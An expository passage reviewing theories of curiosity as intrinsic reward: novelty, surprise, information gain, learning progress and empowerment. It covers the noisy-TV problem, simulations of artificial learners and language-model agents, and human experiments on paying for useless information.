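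Information gain also rewards changes that make the model worse. The player's first guess about the coin machine, 1/2, happens to be right. Her first play moves it to 2/3 or 1/3, which is wrong, but she still receives 0.085 bits. She receives the same amount on the regular machine, where the same change is an improvement. She can't avoid this, because she doesn't know the true probability and can measure only how far her beliefs moved.

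The size of the reward also depends heavily on the imaginary observations. Suppose the player thinks machines are usually regular, and so begins with a hundredth of an observation for each result instead of a whole one. Her first play then raises her estimated probability of the result she sees from 50% to 99%, a reward of 2.3 bits. A second identical result brings about 0.003 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that learners who expect a regular world try as many actions as they can and soon lose interest in repeating them, whether they seek information gain or surprise. An experiment without randomness therefore cannot easily distinguish the two kinds of learner.

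### Learning progress

Learning progress measures whether predictions or performance are getting better. The simplest version, used by Poli and colleagues, is

learning progress = previous error − current error

In their model, the error is the distance between where a hidden cartoon character reappeared and where the model predicted it would. For the arcade, surprise can serve as the error. On the regular machine, surprise averages 0.58 bits over the first four plays and 0.21 over the next four, so the progress is 0.37 bits. By the hundredth play almost no error remains, so progress is close to zero. A random machine also offers almost no progress, because its errors stay large. This is why learning progress suits the chess beginner, who would be discouraged by a reward for winning.

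People have to choose an activity before they know how much they will improve at it, so Poli and colleagues have the learner forecast her own future error. She updates this forecast after each trial by the same rule that reinforcement learning uses to update values. Expected progress is the current error minus the forecast. If her last error was 0.5 and she expects her next to be 0.3, she expects progress of 0.2.

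The forecast depends on a record of past progress, and a person has no such record for an activity she has never tried. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, note that existing versions of learning progress are all backward-looking, and that those which make predictions about new situations extrapolate from similar old ones. A player guided only by her record of progress has no particular reason to walk down the corridor to the third machine. The robot dog described earlier avoided this problem by acting at random part of the time. Novelty, surprise and information gain all give a reason to try something new without random action, at least with the imaginary observations used here.

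### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards being in a position to bring about many different results on purpose. Formally it is the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about what happens next:

empowerment = uncertainty about the next state − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

The calculation uses whichever mixture of actions makes this difference largest.

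Both machines in the arcade have only one button, so they offer no choice and their empowerment is zero. Suppose each had a second button. On the regular machine, the left button now always shows heads and the right one always shows tails. If someone presses each button half the time, seeing which one she presses removes an observer's 1 bit of uncertainty about the screen, so the empowerment is 1 bit. On the coin machine, both buttons toss the coin, so seeing which one she presses doesn't reduce the uncertainty and the empowerment is still zero. A lift with working buttons for four floors would have an empowerment of 2 bits.

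Earlier work usually assumed that the learner already knows what every action does. Gruaz and colleagues instead calculate empowerment from the learner's own estimates, and call the result naive empowerment. On the altered regular machine it starts at zero, because the player expects both buttons to do the same thing. It reaches 0.53 bits after 8 plays of each button and 0.92 after 98. A learner therefore expects to have no control in unexplored places, and if she seeks naive empowerment, she tends to stay in places she already knows. Empowerment may well explain why people enjoy control, and it fits Barto's emphasis on ability, but naive empowerment explains curiosity poorly.

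### From reward to choice

All of these formulas give a reward after a result has arrived, or a score for a place once the learner is in it. To choose between actions, the learner needs their values. In the time-zone example the woman adjusted a value after each answer. A learner with estimated transition probabilities can calculate values instead, using an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

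value of an action = sum over possible next states of: estimated probability × (reward + γ × value of the best action there)

Here γ is the discount factor. Any of the five rewards can replace the term "reward" without changing the rest of the equation, so researchers can compare theories of curiosity by changing a single line of a program.

After 8 plays on each machine, the player is standing between them, and she will return there whichever she chooses. The future part is then the same for both, so only the immediate reward matters. If she seeks surprise, the coin machine gives an expected reward of 1 bit. On the regular machine, she doesn't know that tails will never come, so she expects heads with 90% probability and tails with 10%. Heads would give 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, for an average of 0.47 bits. If she seeks information gain, the same calculation gives about 0.0060 bits for the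 coin machine and 0.0044 for the regular one.

Values rarely translate into choices with complete consistency. Most models use the softmax rule:

probability of choosing an action = e^(β × its value) ÷ sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions

The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how strongly differences in value affect choice. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and at very high values she nearly always takes the best option. With β = 5, a player who seeks surprise picks the coin machine 93% of the time, while one who seeks information gain picks it 50.2% of the time, almost at random.

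Part of that contrast comes from the units, since the information gains are much smaller numbers. With β = 1,000, the player who seeks information gain would choose the coin machine 83% of the time. A fair comparison therefore has to tune β separately for each reward, which is why Gruaz and colleagues do so.

Rewards for knowledge also complicate planning, because every play changes what the player knows and so what the next play is worth. A common shortcut is to calculate values as if the current rewards would never change, then recalculate after every step. A player who plans this way doesn't foresee that a machine will become boring, but soon notices when it does.

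### The noisy-TV problem

The third machine is one step down the corridor, and walking there brings no reward. With γ = 0.9, a player who seeks surprise values playing the coin machine forever at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 bits. She knows nothing about the third machine, so she also expects 1 bit per play from it, but the walk delays every reward by one step, which lowers the total to 9 bits. She therefore stays at the coin machine, and another thousand plays don't change her choice because the sums remain the same.

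After 8 plays at the coin machine, a player who seeks information gain values an endless session there at 0.06 bits and walking to the third machine at 0.76 bits. Both figures are too high because the gains will shrink, but she still leaves for the third machine.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) state the problem formally by splitting each observation into a part that depends on the state of the world and the learner's action, and a part that is pure noise. More data can reduce uncertainty only about the first part. A reward for surprise or prediction error adds the two parts together, so when the noise is large enough, it outweighs everything the learner could usefully find out. In practice, the problem is worse when the learner holds the television's remote control than when the television is already on, because she can then produce random pictures wherever she is.

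Whether novelty avoids the trap depends on what counts as a state. If the coin machine is one state, its novelty drops with use, as it would for any other machine. But if a television shows one of a million pictures at random and each picture counts as a separate state, almost every picture will be new for a very long time. A person who seeks novelty then has a reason to keep watching.

Modirshanechi and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 500 simulated agents for each type of reward. Each agent searched five times for a goal in an environment where some actions led at random from one state to another. From the second search to the fifth, agents that sought information gain spent less and less time in the random part, while agents that sought novelty or surprise spent more and more. By the fifth search, more than half of the surprise-seekers had failed to get out within 3,000 actions.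 Novelty is also vulnerable to noise, but less so than surprise, since the novelty-seekers did much better and still reached the goal faster than agents acting at random.

A preference for moderate difficulty, which Berlyne and Loewenstein both allowed for, does not stop a learner from getting stuck on something unlearnable. Ten and colleagues describe someone trying to predict a screen that switches at random between black and white. She will be right half the time, however long she tries. If people simply preferred tasks they had half mastered, she would keep at this one forever. Under Schmidhuber's reward for improvement, she would have no reason to continue, since she isn't improving.

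Hou and colleagues built a new version of that reward. One neural network predicts the next observation. A second estimates what the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero when the information gain is zero and otherwise at least a constant positive multiple of it. They also describe the reward as rising and falling with information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that.

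In one test, an agent controlled a car in a valley and tried to reach as many combinations of position and speed as possible. A noisy version added a control that froze the car and filled the display with random numbers. An older curiosity method, which rewards errors in predicting whatever the agent can influence, covered 91% of the combinations without the noise and 13% with it. The learning-progress agent covered 77% and 67%. Four of its six rivals did better than it without the noise. With the noise, the best rival reached 61%, and the learning-progress agent's lead was small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment supports the claim that learning progress resists noise, but it doesn't show that learning progress is the best reward in general.

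### Does getting worse count as progress?

Suppose that after the eighth play an engineer rewires the regular machine so that it always shows tails. The player's surprise rises from 0.17 bits on the eighth play to 3.32 bits on the ninth. Her learning progress, by the formula of Poli and colleagues, is −3.15 bits, which gives her a strong reason to leave just when she could learn something new from the machine.

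In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, a short reply to a later review by Poli and colleagues, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) object to the signed formula on these grounds. They propose ignoring the sign, so that a change of 3.15 bits in either direction counts as 3.15 bits of progress. They argue partly from machine learning, where agents need to return to a task when their errors rise because the task has changed or because they have begun to forget how to do it.

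They also cite a 2012 study of people by Anne Collins and Etienne Koechlin. About 5% of responses were exploratory while a task was stable. This rose to 40% three or four trials after the task changed, then fell slowly back to 5%. A formula that uses absolute values predicts this pattern, while a signed formula has trouble explaining it. But the participants may have been exploring only to find the correct response again. In that case, the rising error signalled a need to explore but was not rewarding in itself.

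The signed formula can still reward the player for learning the rewired machine. If she stays for two more plays, her surprise falls to 2.46 bits and then to 2, so her progress is positive again. She only has to get past the first bad result, and a learner who averages her errors over several plays, or who is slow to give up, might do so.

Using absolute values creates its own problem. Suppose the coin machine's first eight results are heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, tails. The player's surprise goes 1, 1.58, 1, 1.32, 1, 1.22, 1, 1.17 bits, because her estimate keeps shifting slightly towards whichever side is ahead. The signed changes add up to −0.17 bits and the absolute changes to 2.43. On the regular machine, both formulas give 0.83. A player rewarded for every absolute change would therefore much prefer the coin machine, and the noisy-TV problem would return.

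Averaging helps the player tell the two machines apart. If she compares her mean surprise over the first four plays with her mean over the next four, the coin machine shows progress of 0.13 bits and the regular machine 0.37, under either formula. Ten and colleagues point out that comparisons over a short stretch are unreliable when performance is noisy, while those over a long stretch need more data and time. Even with averaging, a machine that someone rewired at unpredictable moments would keep a learner playing indefinitely if she were rewarded for absolute changes in her errors, since they would go on rising and falling. If she were rewarded for signed changes, the rises and falls would cancel out over a long run.

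Information gain handles the rewired machine without any choice about signs. It measures how much the model changed, and the first tails changes it a lot. The reward for that play is 0.0375 bits, about fifty times what another heads would have earned. On the coin machine, information gain keeps shrinking. But the learner needs a full set of probabilities to compute it, whereas learning progress requires only some record of how well she has been doing, so people might use learning progress as a simpler substitute.

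Chartouny and colleagues and Ten and colleagues agree that there is no standard formula for learning progress. Researchers have measured it as the fall in prediction error, the absolute change in the percentage of correct answers, the absolute change in competence at reaching a goal, and the change in the precision of an internal model. Two experiments described as tests of learning progress can therefore test different hypotheses. The best evidence on whether the sign of the change matters would come from a task that people can leave at any time and that suddenly becomes harder to predict, with no prize for correct predictions.

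### What each reward predicts

In the arcade, the easy option is the regular machine after 98 plays, and the learnable option is the same machine during its first few plays. The random option is the coin machine after many plays, and the unvisited option is the machine down the corridor. The entries for empowerment assume machines with two buttons.

| Reward | Easy | Learnable | Random | Unvisited |
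|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Low, because often visited | Falls with visits, whatever is learned | Low if the machine counts as one state, high if each new picture counts as another | Highest |
| Surprise | Near zero | High at first, then falls | Stays high | High |
| Information gain | Near zero | High at first, then falls fast | Falls towards zero, more slowly than for the regular machine | High |
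| Learning progress, signed | Near zero, and negative if the machine changes | High while errors fall | Near zero on average | No record to judge by |
| Learning progress, absolute | Near zero, and high if the machine changes | High while errors fall | Near zero if errors are averaged, otherwise high | No record to judge by |
| Naive empowerment | High | Rises as the player learns what the buttons do | Near zero | Zero |

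## What does a learner gain from being rewarded for knowledge?

The woman at the bus stop will probably never use what she learned about time zones. Finding out may still be rewarding because curiosity leads people, at other times, to things they turn out to need. Researchers have explored this idea mostly in simulations, where they give artificial learners different rewards and compare how well the learners do at another task, such as finding food or mapping a maze.

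### How a reward for exploring could evolve

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked whether a simulated animal would eat more if it were rewarded for other things besides eating. Their argument depends on separating reward from fitness. Fitness stands for reproductive success, and they measured it by the number of meals in a lifetime. Reward is the signal the animal learns from, and evolution could attach it to anything the animal senses. They tried many rules for calculating reward. Under each rule, an animal learned from scratch for a whole lifetime, and they averaged the number of meals over a range of environments.

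The candidates always include a rule that rewards only eating, so the best rule produces at least as many meals as that one. The best rule produces more if rewarding some other activity teaches the animal something that helps it eat later.

In one simulation, the animal lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box closed again after ten steps on average. The boxes stayed in place throughout an animal's life, but their corners varied between animals, so each had to learn its own route. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rules for rewarding the animal based on whether it was hungry and whether each box was closed, open or just opened.

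In the harder version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best rule rewarded eating and penalized hunger, but the penalty was smaller just after a hungry animal opened a box (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Animals with this rule played with the empty boxes, so they already knew the way when food appeared. They then ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Under the best rule that rewarded only eating, animals mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Under some other rules, animals opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

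The other simulation shows a much larger difference. A bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can see only from the same square. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans ahead using counts of what happened before, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. Birds whose only reward was eating got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, because they kept expecting food where they had found it before. Birds that moved at random ate about 61. Birds with the best rule ate about 409. Their rule gave a small reward for eating and a weight almost seven times as large to variety:

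reward for variety = 1 − 1 ÷ (steps since the bird last took this action in this place)

The bird gets no reward for immediately repeating an action and a reward of 0.9 for an action it last took ten steps ago. Because the reward recovers over time, the bird never stops patrolling, which is useful when the worms keep moving.

The bird needs this extra reward because its abilities are limited. If it could remember where it had looked and work out where the worm might be, a reward for eating would be enough. Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for such limits, including lives too short to learn everything from experience.

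The simulations are good evidence that a reward for exploring could evolve, but weaker evidence that a reward for knowledge could. One of the winning rules rewards the animal for opening boxes and the other for not repeating itself, regardless of what it learns. Singh and colleagues did not include rules that reward information gain or learning progress, so the simulations could not have selected them.

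### Curiosity as a guide to what will be useful

In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020), Dubey and Griffiths work out what a learner with limited time ought to study, then test whether people study it.

Suppose a learner will meet various things again, and each time she will receive a reward if she responds correctly. For each thing, her *exposure* h is how often she has met it so far. Her *confidence* c is the probability that she would respond correctly. Her *need* p is the probability that it will be the next thing to come up. Confidence grows with exposure, but by less each time:

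c = 1 − e^(−h)

One exposure raises her confidence from 0 to 63%, a second to 86% and a third to 95%. The value of everything she knows is her chance of getting the next thing right, which is the sum of p × c over all the things she might meet. To decide what to study, she asks how fast this sum would rise with a little more exposure to each one. The answer is the derivative of p × c with respect to h:

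usefulness of further exposure = p × e^(−h)

Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity is how people approximate this quantity. Which things people are most curious about then depends on how need, p, relates to exposure, h. If the two are unrelated, p is the same for familiar and unfamiliar things, and curiosity falls with exposure as e^(−h). If need grows in proportion to exposure, because things that came up often will come up often again, curiosity follows h × e^(−h).

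| Exposure | Confidence | Curiosity if need is unrelated to exposure | Curiosity if need grows with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In the third column, the newest thing is always the most attractive, while in the last column, curiosity peaks at one exposure. A learner has little reason to study something she has never met, because it will probably never come up, or something she meets every day, because she already knows it. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who is more likely to wonder about the weather there than in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If she takes a job in Kakamega, her past no longer predicts what she will need, and the unfamiliar weather becomes more interesting.

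On this account, preferring novelty and preferring moderate gaps in knowledge are the same strategy in different circumstances. The account puts a moderate gap at 63% confidence. That figure depends on the assumed curve, but the general pattern holds for any curve that flattens as exposure grows. Loewenstein used a formula from information theory, −c × log c, which also rises and then falls but peaks at 37%.

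To test the theory, Dubey and Griffiths asked 303 online participants to rate how confident they were that they knew the answers to 40 trivia questions and how curious they were about each answer. Participants then went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting an extra ten seconds. Finally, they answered ten of the questions for 8 cents each. Before the waiting stage, one group learned that this quiz would favour the questions they had felt confident about, while the other learned that it would draw questions at random.

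As predicted, people in the first group were most likely to reveal an answer when they were moderately confident, and people in the second were more likely to reveal one the less confident they were. The curve that Dubey and Griffiths fitted to the first group peaks at about 48% confidence. This is well below 63%, but need in this quiz rose with confidence instead of exposure. If need were proportional to confidence, c, the theory would predict curiosity of c × (1 − c), which peaks at 50%.

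The result fits the theory, but anyone studying for a paid quiz would behave in much the same way. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately leave open whether the motive is intrinsic. Participants didn't rate their curiosity again after hearing how the quiz would work, so the experiment shows that they changed what they looked up, but not that they became curious about different things. Their earlier ratings are better evidence about curiosity. In both groups, these ratings peaked at moderate confidence, as the theory predicts if people normally assume that familiar things will come up again. However, the relationship was weak (a correlation of about 0.2), and Loewenstein's theory predicts the same peak.

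The full model also lets some things be easier to learn than others. If a is the ease of learning, confidence becomes 1 − e^(−a × h) and curiosity becomes p × a × e^(−a × h). Take an easy game with a = 1 and a hard one with a = 0.2, equally likely to come up. At first, curiosity about the easy game is five times as high. After two exposures to each, curiosity about them is about equal, and after four it is about five times as high for the hard game. A learner should therefore start with easy things and move on to harder ones. If her time is short, she should spend most of it on things of medium difficulty, because she soon masters the easy ones and learns too little about the hard ones in the time she has.

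In a second experiment, 209 people practised three games in which they had to discover the arrow keys that opened a pair of boxes. Each box needed one key press in the easy game, three in the medium game and six in the hard game. After four guesses at each game, people spent most of their 30 practice guesses on the medium one. After eight guesses at each, they spent most on the hard one. Another group had only four guesses at each but knew that the hard game had an 80% chance of coming up in a bonus round worth 25 cents, and they also practised it most. A reward for learning progress would explain the move to harder games but not the effect of the 80% chance, which the bonus might explain without any curiosity.

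### Why the best reward depends on the place

Dubey and Griffiths' learner can study anything at any moment. In a maze, a learner would have to reach a place before studying it, and an action tried out of curiosity might take it a long way back. Gruaz and colleagues studied how these constraints affect six intrinsic rewards, which did not include learning progress. Four are novelty, surprise, information gain and naive empowerment. The fifth, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards surprise together with variety in the agent's own actions. The sixth, successor-predecessor exploration, rewards reaching a place that is easy to reach from the agent's current location but hard to reach from everywhere else.

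The agents were scored on three objectives. *State discovery* is how much of the maze an agent has visited. *Model accuracy* is how close its estimated transition probabilities are to the true ones. *Uniform state visitation* is how evenly it spreads its visits, which matters if something valuable might appear anywhere at any time.

Most of the mazes had 100 states, with 64 in four rooms and the rest in corridors. Neutral mazes had only ordinary rooms. Sink mazes had a room with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it. Gruaz and colleagues compare a sink to scrolling on a phone, which is easy to start from anywhere and hard to stop. Source mazes had a room with 50 extra connections leading out, like an airport. In stochastic mazes, actions in one room led to a random neighbouring state. Mixed mazes had one room of each kind. The agents explored 50 mazes of each class for 2,000 steps.

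In neutral mazes, agents that sought novelty, surprise or information gain discovered new states at about the same rate. In mazes with a sink, a room that many actions lead to, agents that sought novelty discovered the rest of the maze faster than agents that sought information gain. An agent that seeks information gain is rewarded for learning where each untried action leads, so it keeps trying actions that return it to the sink. An agent that seeks novelty often chooses a corridor it knows is rarely visited over an action it has never tried, so it falls into the sink less often.

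The same preference is a handicap in a maze with many branches. Gruaz and colleagues took a maze with a sink and gradually changed the other 96 states from a straight line into a tree. Novelty seekers were among the best in the straight line but among the worst at discovery and model accuracy in the tree, because they followed one promising branch and missed others beside it. They also did poorly at modelling source mazes, because learning where 50 exits lead requires returning to the same room many times, and a novelty seeker avoids places it has just been.

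Random rooms mainly hurt agents that sought surprise or followed the maximum occupancy principle. These agents learned a good deal about the maze, then settled in the random room, so their visits became very uneven. Agents that sought information gain did not settle there, but they wandered almost at random once they had little left to learn about the maze.

Gruaz and colleagues tested whether any ranking of the rewards held across mazes by creating 135 more classes of maze, varying the branching and the number and size of the rooms. On average, information gain did best on discovery and model accuracy, and novelty did best on even coverage. The researchers then rewarded agents with a weighted sum of information gain and novelty. With half or three quarters of the weight on information gain, these agents came close to the best single reward on all three objectives, and occasionally beat it.

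Gruaz and colleagues also tested whether curiosity helps an agent find an extrinsic reward, a question Singh and colleagues had asked earlier. Information gain did best when the reward was in the maze from the start. It also did best when the reward appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned where it was. In that case, the agent needed an accurate model to reach the reward quickly. Novelty did best when the late reward appeared unannounced, because novelty seekers were still visiting every part of the maze. Agents with three quarters of the weight on information gain came close to the best in all three cases.

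Gruaz and colleagues conclude that novelty and information gain are the two main axes of curiosity, but they combined only this pair in their simulations, and another pair might do as well. Their agents also had perfect memory and could plan through the whole maze. People seem to plan much less in complicated environments, so a reward that works well for a perfect planner might not be the best one for them.

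### Curiosity rewards in AI agents

The agents in these mazes can always identify their current state. An agent that plays a video game receives only pixels, and counting visits is little help when almost every image is new. In 2017 and 2018, Deepak Pathak, Yuri Burda and their colleagues therefore returned to Schmidhuber's first approach and rewarded neural networks for errors in predicting what they would see next. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe this reward as surprisingly effective in predictable environments, but it fails in noisy ones. Papers from 2025 and 2026 examine other ways a curiosity reward can fail, and whether language models could supply a better one.

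The mazes of Gruaz and colleagues contained no dangers. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested agents on a grid with lava that killed them and ice that made them slide unpredictably. Over 10,000 steps, agents that sought information gain discovered the most squares, but they kept testing the ice and often slid into the lava. Agents that sought empowerment stayed at the starting point and never died. Agents rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided the ice and lava once they had recognised them. They discovered more squares per death than agents that sought only information gain, which suggests that empowerment can make exploration safer even though it is a poor reason to explore. The benefit was smaller for a neural-network agent that had to learn from images, and the experiment with the simpler agents used only five runs.

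An agent can also maximise its reward and still learn less than it could have. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects the machine, it finds out at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. If it plays, the display keeps showing digits, which the agent controls, and random colours. The agent already knows the rules of the display and can observe the alarm either way.

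Viteri and colleagues say that one way of acting explores better than another if the records from the first could be used to reconstruct what the second would have shown, but not the reverse. By this test, inspecting is better than playing. An agent that inspected can imitate the display by following the known rules and tossing a coin for the colours, and it can copy the alarm's behaviour from its records. An agent that played can't reconstruct the answer it skipped, because the alarm might still ring however long it has been silent.

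Several common rewards still favour playing. The random colours stay surprising forever, and the digits give the agent a little empowerment. A reward for rarely seen observations also favours playing if the agent has at least 64 steps, because a blank display soon becomes familiar.

Information gain does better. With the probabilities that Viteri and colleagues assign, the agent has 2 bits to learn about whether and when the alarm will ring. Inspection provides one of them immediately. An agent that plays and waits forever will eventually get both, so if it adds up its information gain over an endless future, it has no preference between inspecting and waiting. Any discounting of later rewards makes it prefer inspection. Viteri and colleagues also prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent rules none of them out beforehand, total information gain always gives a higher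 score to better exploration. These results concern ideal agents, and a real one might never find the behaviour that maximises its reward.

### Can language models be curious?

Information gain is hard to calculate for a neural network, which normally has no explicit list of possible worlds and their probabilities. Learning progress is easier to define, but measuring it usually means retraining the network after every observation. Language models may not need this retraining because they can pick up a pattern from examples in their input while their weights stay the same, an ability known as in-context learning. Elmoznino and colleagues used in-context learning to build a curiosity reward. A model predicts later observations twice, once with a particular observation in its input and once with that observation hidden. The reward is how much the observation improves the predictions.

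They prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can match expected information gain in every environment. One reason is that an observation can improve a prediction without teaching the model anything general. If a record of someone's bus journey leaves out the stop where she changed buses, learning that stop makes her next location easier to predict but may reveal nothing new about how the buses run. The difficulty disappears when the result of each action doesn't depend on earlier results, as in a series of separate laboratory tests. The reward then approaches information gain as the series gets longer.

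In one test, Elmoznino and colleagues had agents play the code-breaking game Mastermind. Agents with the new reward did about as well as agents trained directly to find the code, and so did agents rewarded for surprise. When the researchers made one colour produce unreliable feedback, the agents rewarded for surprise did worse than agents that guessed at random, while those with the new reward still did well. The pattern was similar in a game about the effects of potions. These experiments used small models trained for each task. The method may work less well with general-purpose language models because they are often less well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give match how often things happen less closely.

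In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore by varying their output, which is not the same as trying to learn. Their definition of curiosity follows the work of Schmidhuber, a co-author. Under this definition, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions and improve those predictions from what it observes. It must also choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns after the observations have left its input. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate.

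For example, suppose an agent is studying a new material. Amayuelas and colleagues would call the agent curious if it kept several competing hypotheses, ran the experiment whose result would best distinguish them, and used that result to choose the next experiment. They would not call it curious if it only generated many hypotheses and tested them in any order.

Some methods described as "curiosity" don't meet this definition. For example, CDE (2025) gives a language model a bonus for responses to which it assigns low probability, so the bonus depends on the model's own words rather than on how the world responds. WorldLLM comes closer. It keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them as it observes results, and chooses actions using rewards based on its predictions. Rewarding prediction error worked best, while rewarding learning progress worked less well because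 progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery measures a language model's degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the change.

Amayuelas and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and part of their argument is about what "curiosity" should mean. They acknowledge that systems such as AlphaEvolve have discovered new algorithms for problems that people set, so an agent can make discoveries without being curious in their sense. The requirement to retain what was learned is also questionable, because someone can be very curious about a trivia answer and forget it by the next morning. Retention seems more important for interest, which has to build on earlier knowledge.

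Researchers have proposed a useful test of whether an agent acts in order to learn. If two actions help equally with its task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when they remove the curiosity reward.

None of these systems fully chooses its own questions. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) suggests that an agent might choose its own goals by picking those with the largest expected sum of reward prediction errors, with later errors discounted. This sum equals the value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's current estimate of that value. If reaching the end of a maze is worth 0.8 and the agent expects only 0.3, the goal has an attraction of 0.5. Once the agent has learned the way, it expects 0.8, so the attraction falls to zero and it moves on to another goal. The agent could not cheat by making everything rewarding, because it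 would soon expect those rewards too.

The agent has to choose before it knows the 0.8. If it could calculate that figure exactly, it would already expect it, and the attraction would be zero. It therefore needs some other sign that a goal will turn out better than it expects, such as how similar goals turned out in the past.

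## Do people pay for information as they pay for food or money?

Simulated learners seek knowledge because a programmer gave them a reward for it. To find out whether people have such a reward too, researchers offer them information they cannot use and see what they will give up to get it. The information has to be useless because the wish to avoid a bad house or an illness is enough to explain why people pay surveyors and doctors for facts.

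### Tokens and seconds

In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues ran three experiments with students at the California Institute of Technology. The students read trivia questions, guessed the answers, and rated their curiosity and their confidence. Curiosity was highest when confidence was about 46%.

In one of the experiments, ten students had 25 tokens and 50 questions, and could spend one token to see each answer. Another 20 students had to wait for the answers instead. After each guess, the answer took between 5 and 25 seconds to appear. They didn't know how long it would take and could give up at any moment. Students in both groups were more likely to spend a token or wait for the answer when they were more curious, and this relationship held individually for 28 of the 30 students. In the waiting group, an increase of one standard deviation in curiosity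 was associated with 3.7 more seconds of waiting.

The tokens had no cash value and could buy only answers, so how students spent them shows which answers they preferred, but not how much they valued an answer compared with anything else. Waiting for an answer does take time that students could have used for something else, but not much.

Marvin and Shohamy (2016), in *Curiosity and Reward*, also used waiting time, with 84 people and 69 questions. For each question, participants could say they knew the answer, skip the question, or wait a stated 10 to 30 seconds for the answer. The session lasted an hour no matter how many questions they skipped. Each extra point of curiosity on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of waiting by almost five. Someone with a 50% chance of waiting when their curiosity was 4 would have an 83% chance when it was 5.

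That figure may be too high, because participants rated their curiosity only after they finished choosing. Someone who remembers waiting half a minute for an answer may conclude that she was curious about it. The students in Kang's study rated their curiosity before they paid, so those results don't have this problem.

### Electric shocks for magic tricks

Giving up a few seconds in a laboratory is a small sacrifice. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) asked people to risk an electric shock for information or, on the same terms, for food. Thirty-two people, who had not eaten shortly beforehand, watched videos of magic tricks and looked at pictures of food. After each one, they rated how much they wanted to know the secret or eat the food. They then saw their chances on a wheel of fortune and decided whether to gamble.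 If they won, they might learn how the trick worked or receive the food after the session. If they lost, they could expect a shock. They had already felt a sample shock, and they wore the electrodes throughout.

People gambled less often as the probability of a shock rose. At any given probability, they gambled more often for tricks they were more curious about and for food they wanted more. A one-unit increase in the rating multiplied the odds of gambling by about 3.2 for tricks and 3.1 for food.

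In a second experiment, 29 people estimated their chance of winning on the wheel before they decided whether to gamble. They again gambled more often when they were more curious, but curiosity did not noticeably change their estimates. A model in which curiosity had no effect on the estimates explained them far better than one in which it did. Participants therefore apparently gambled despite understanding the risk, not because curiosity made them too optimistic about winning.

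The close match between tricks and food did not hold when 61 more people did the task in a brain scanner, half of them with trivia questions in place of tricks. Their food ratings predicted gambling more strongly than their curiosity ratings did. The two ratings also measure different things, so a 5 for a magic trick may reflect a weaker desire than a 5 for a sandwich. The experiments show that both curiosity and hunger can outweigh a risk of pain, but they do not establish how much people value information relative to food.

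### A price in cents and juice

*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured the value of information in money. In the study, 565 people chose repeatedly between two lotteries. Each lottery showed four stacks of coins worth a cent apiece, and the participant would win one stack from the lottery she chose. The lottery's colour indicated whether she would find out immediately which stack she had won. If not, the money was just added to her total. The instructions made clear that finding out could not change the amount.

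People chose the informative lottery 69% of the time. The researchers priced the information by calculating how much more an uninformative lottery had to pay for people to choose it as often as an informative one. The difference was 1 cent, or 17% of the average lottery payout in the task.

Four monkeys did a similar task for juice, choosing with their eyes. Information affected the choices of all four, and one gave up 0.048 millilitres of juice for it, or 16% of the average reward. The monkeys always saw the result shortly before the juice arrived, so they did not need the earlier information to get ready to drink.

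A reward for knowledge should be larger when there is more to find out. People paid 1.06 cents for news of an uncertain result, but they also paid 0.72 cents when all four stacks were the same height and there was nothing to learn, so only about a third of a cent depended on uncertainty. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people paid when there was nothing to learn because they wanted confirmation that the money was coming. The effect of uncertainty is still convincing because all four monkeys showed it too. It also appeared both in people who liked risky lotteries and in people who avoided them, so it was not a by-product of enjoying risk.

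The experiment also tested what kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose one lottery pays 0 or 10 cents with equal probability, and another pays 0 or 10 cents with a probability of 25% each and 5 cents the rest of the time. News of the result carries less surprise on average for the first lottery, 1 bit against 1.5. But the first lottery has the larger standard deviation, 5 cents against about 3.5, because its results lie further from the average. Both people and monkeys placed more value on news of lotteries like the first, so they were not valuing information by the number of bits.

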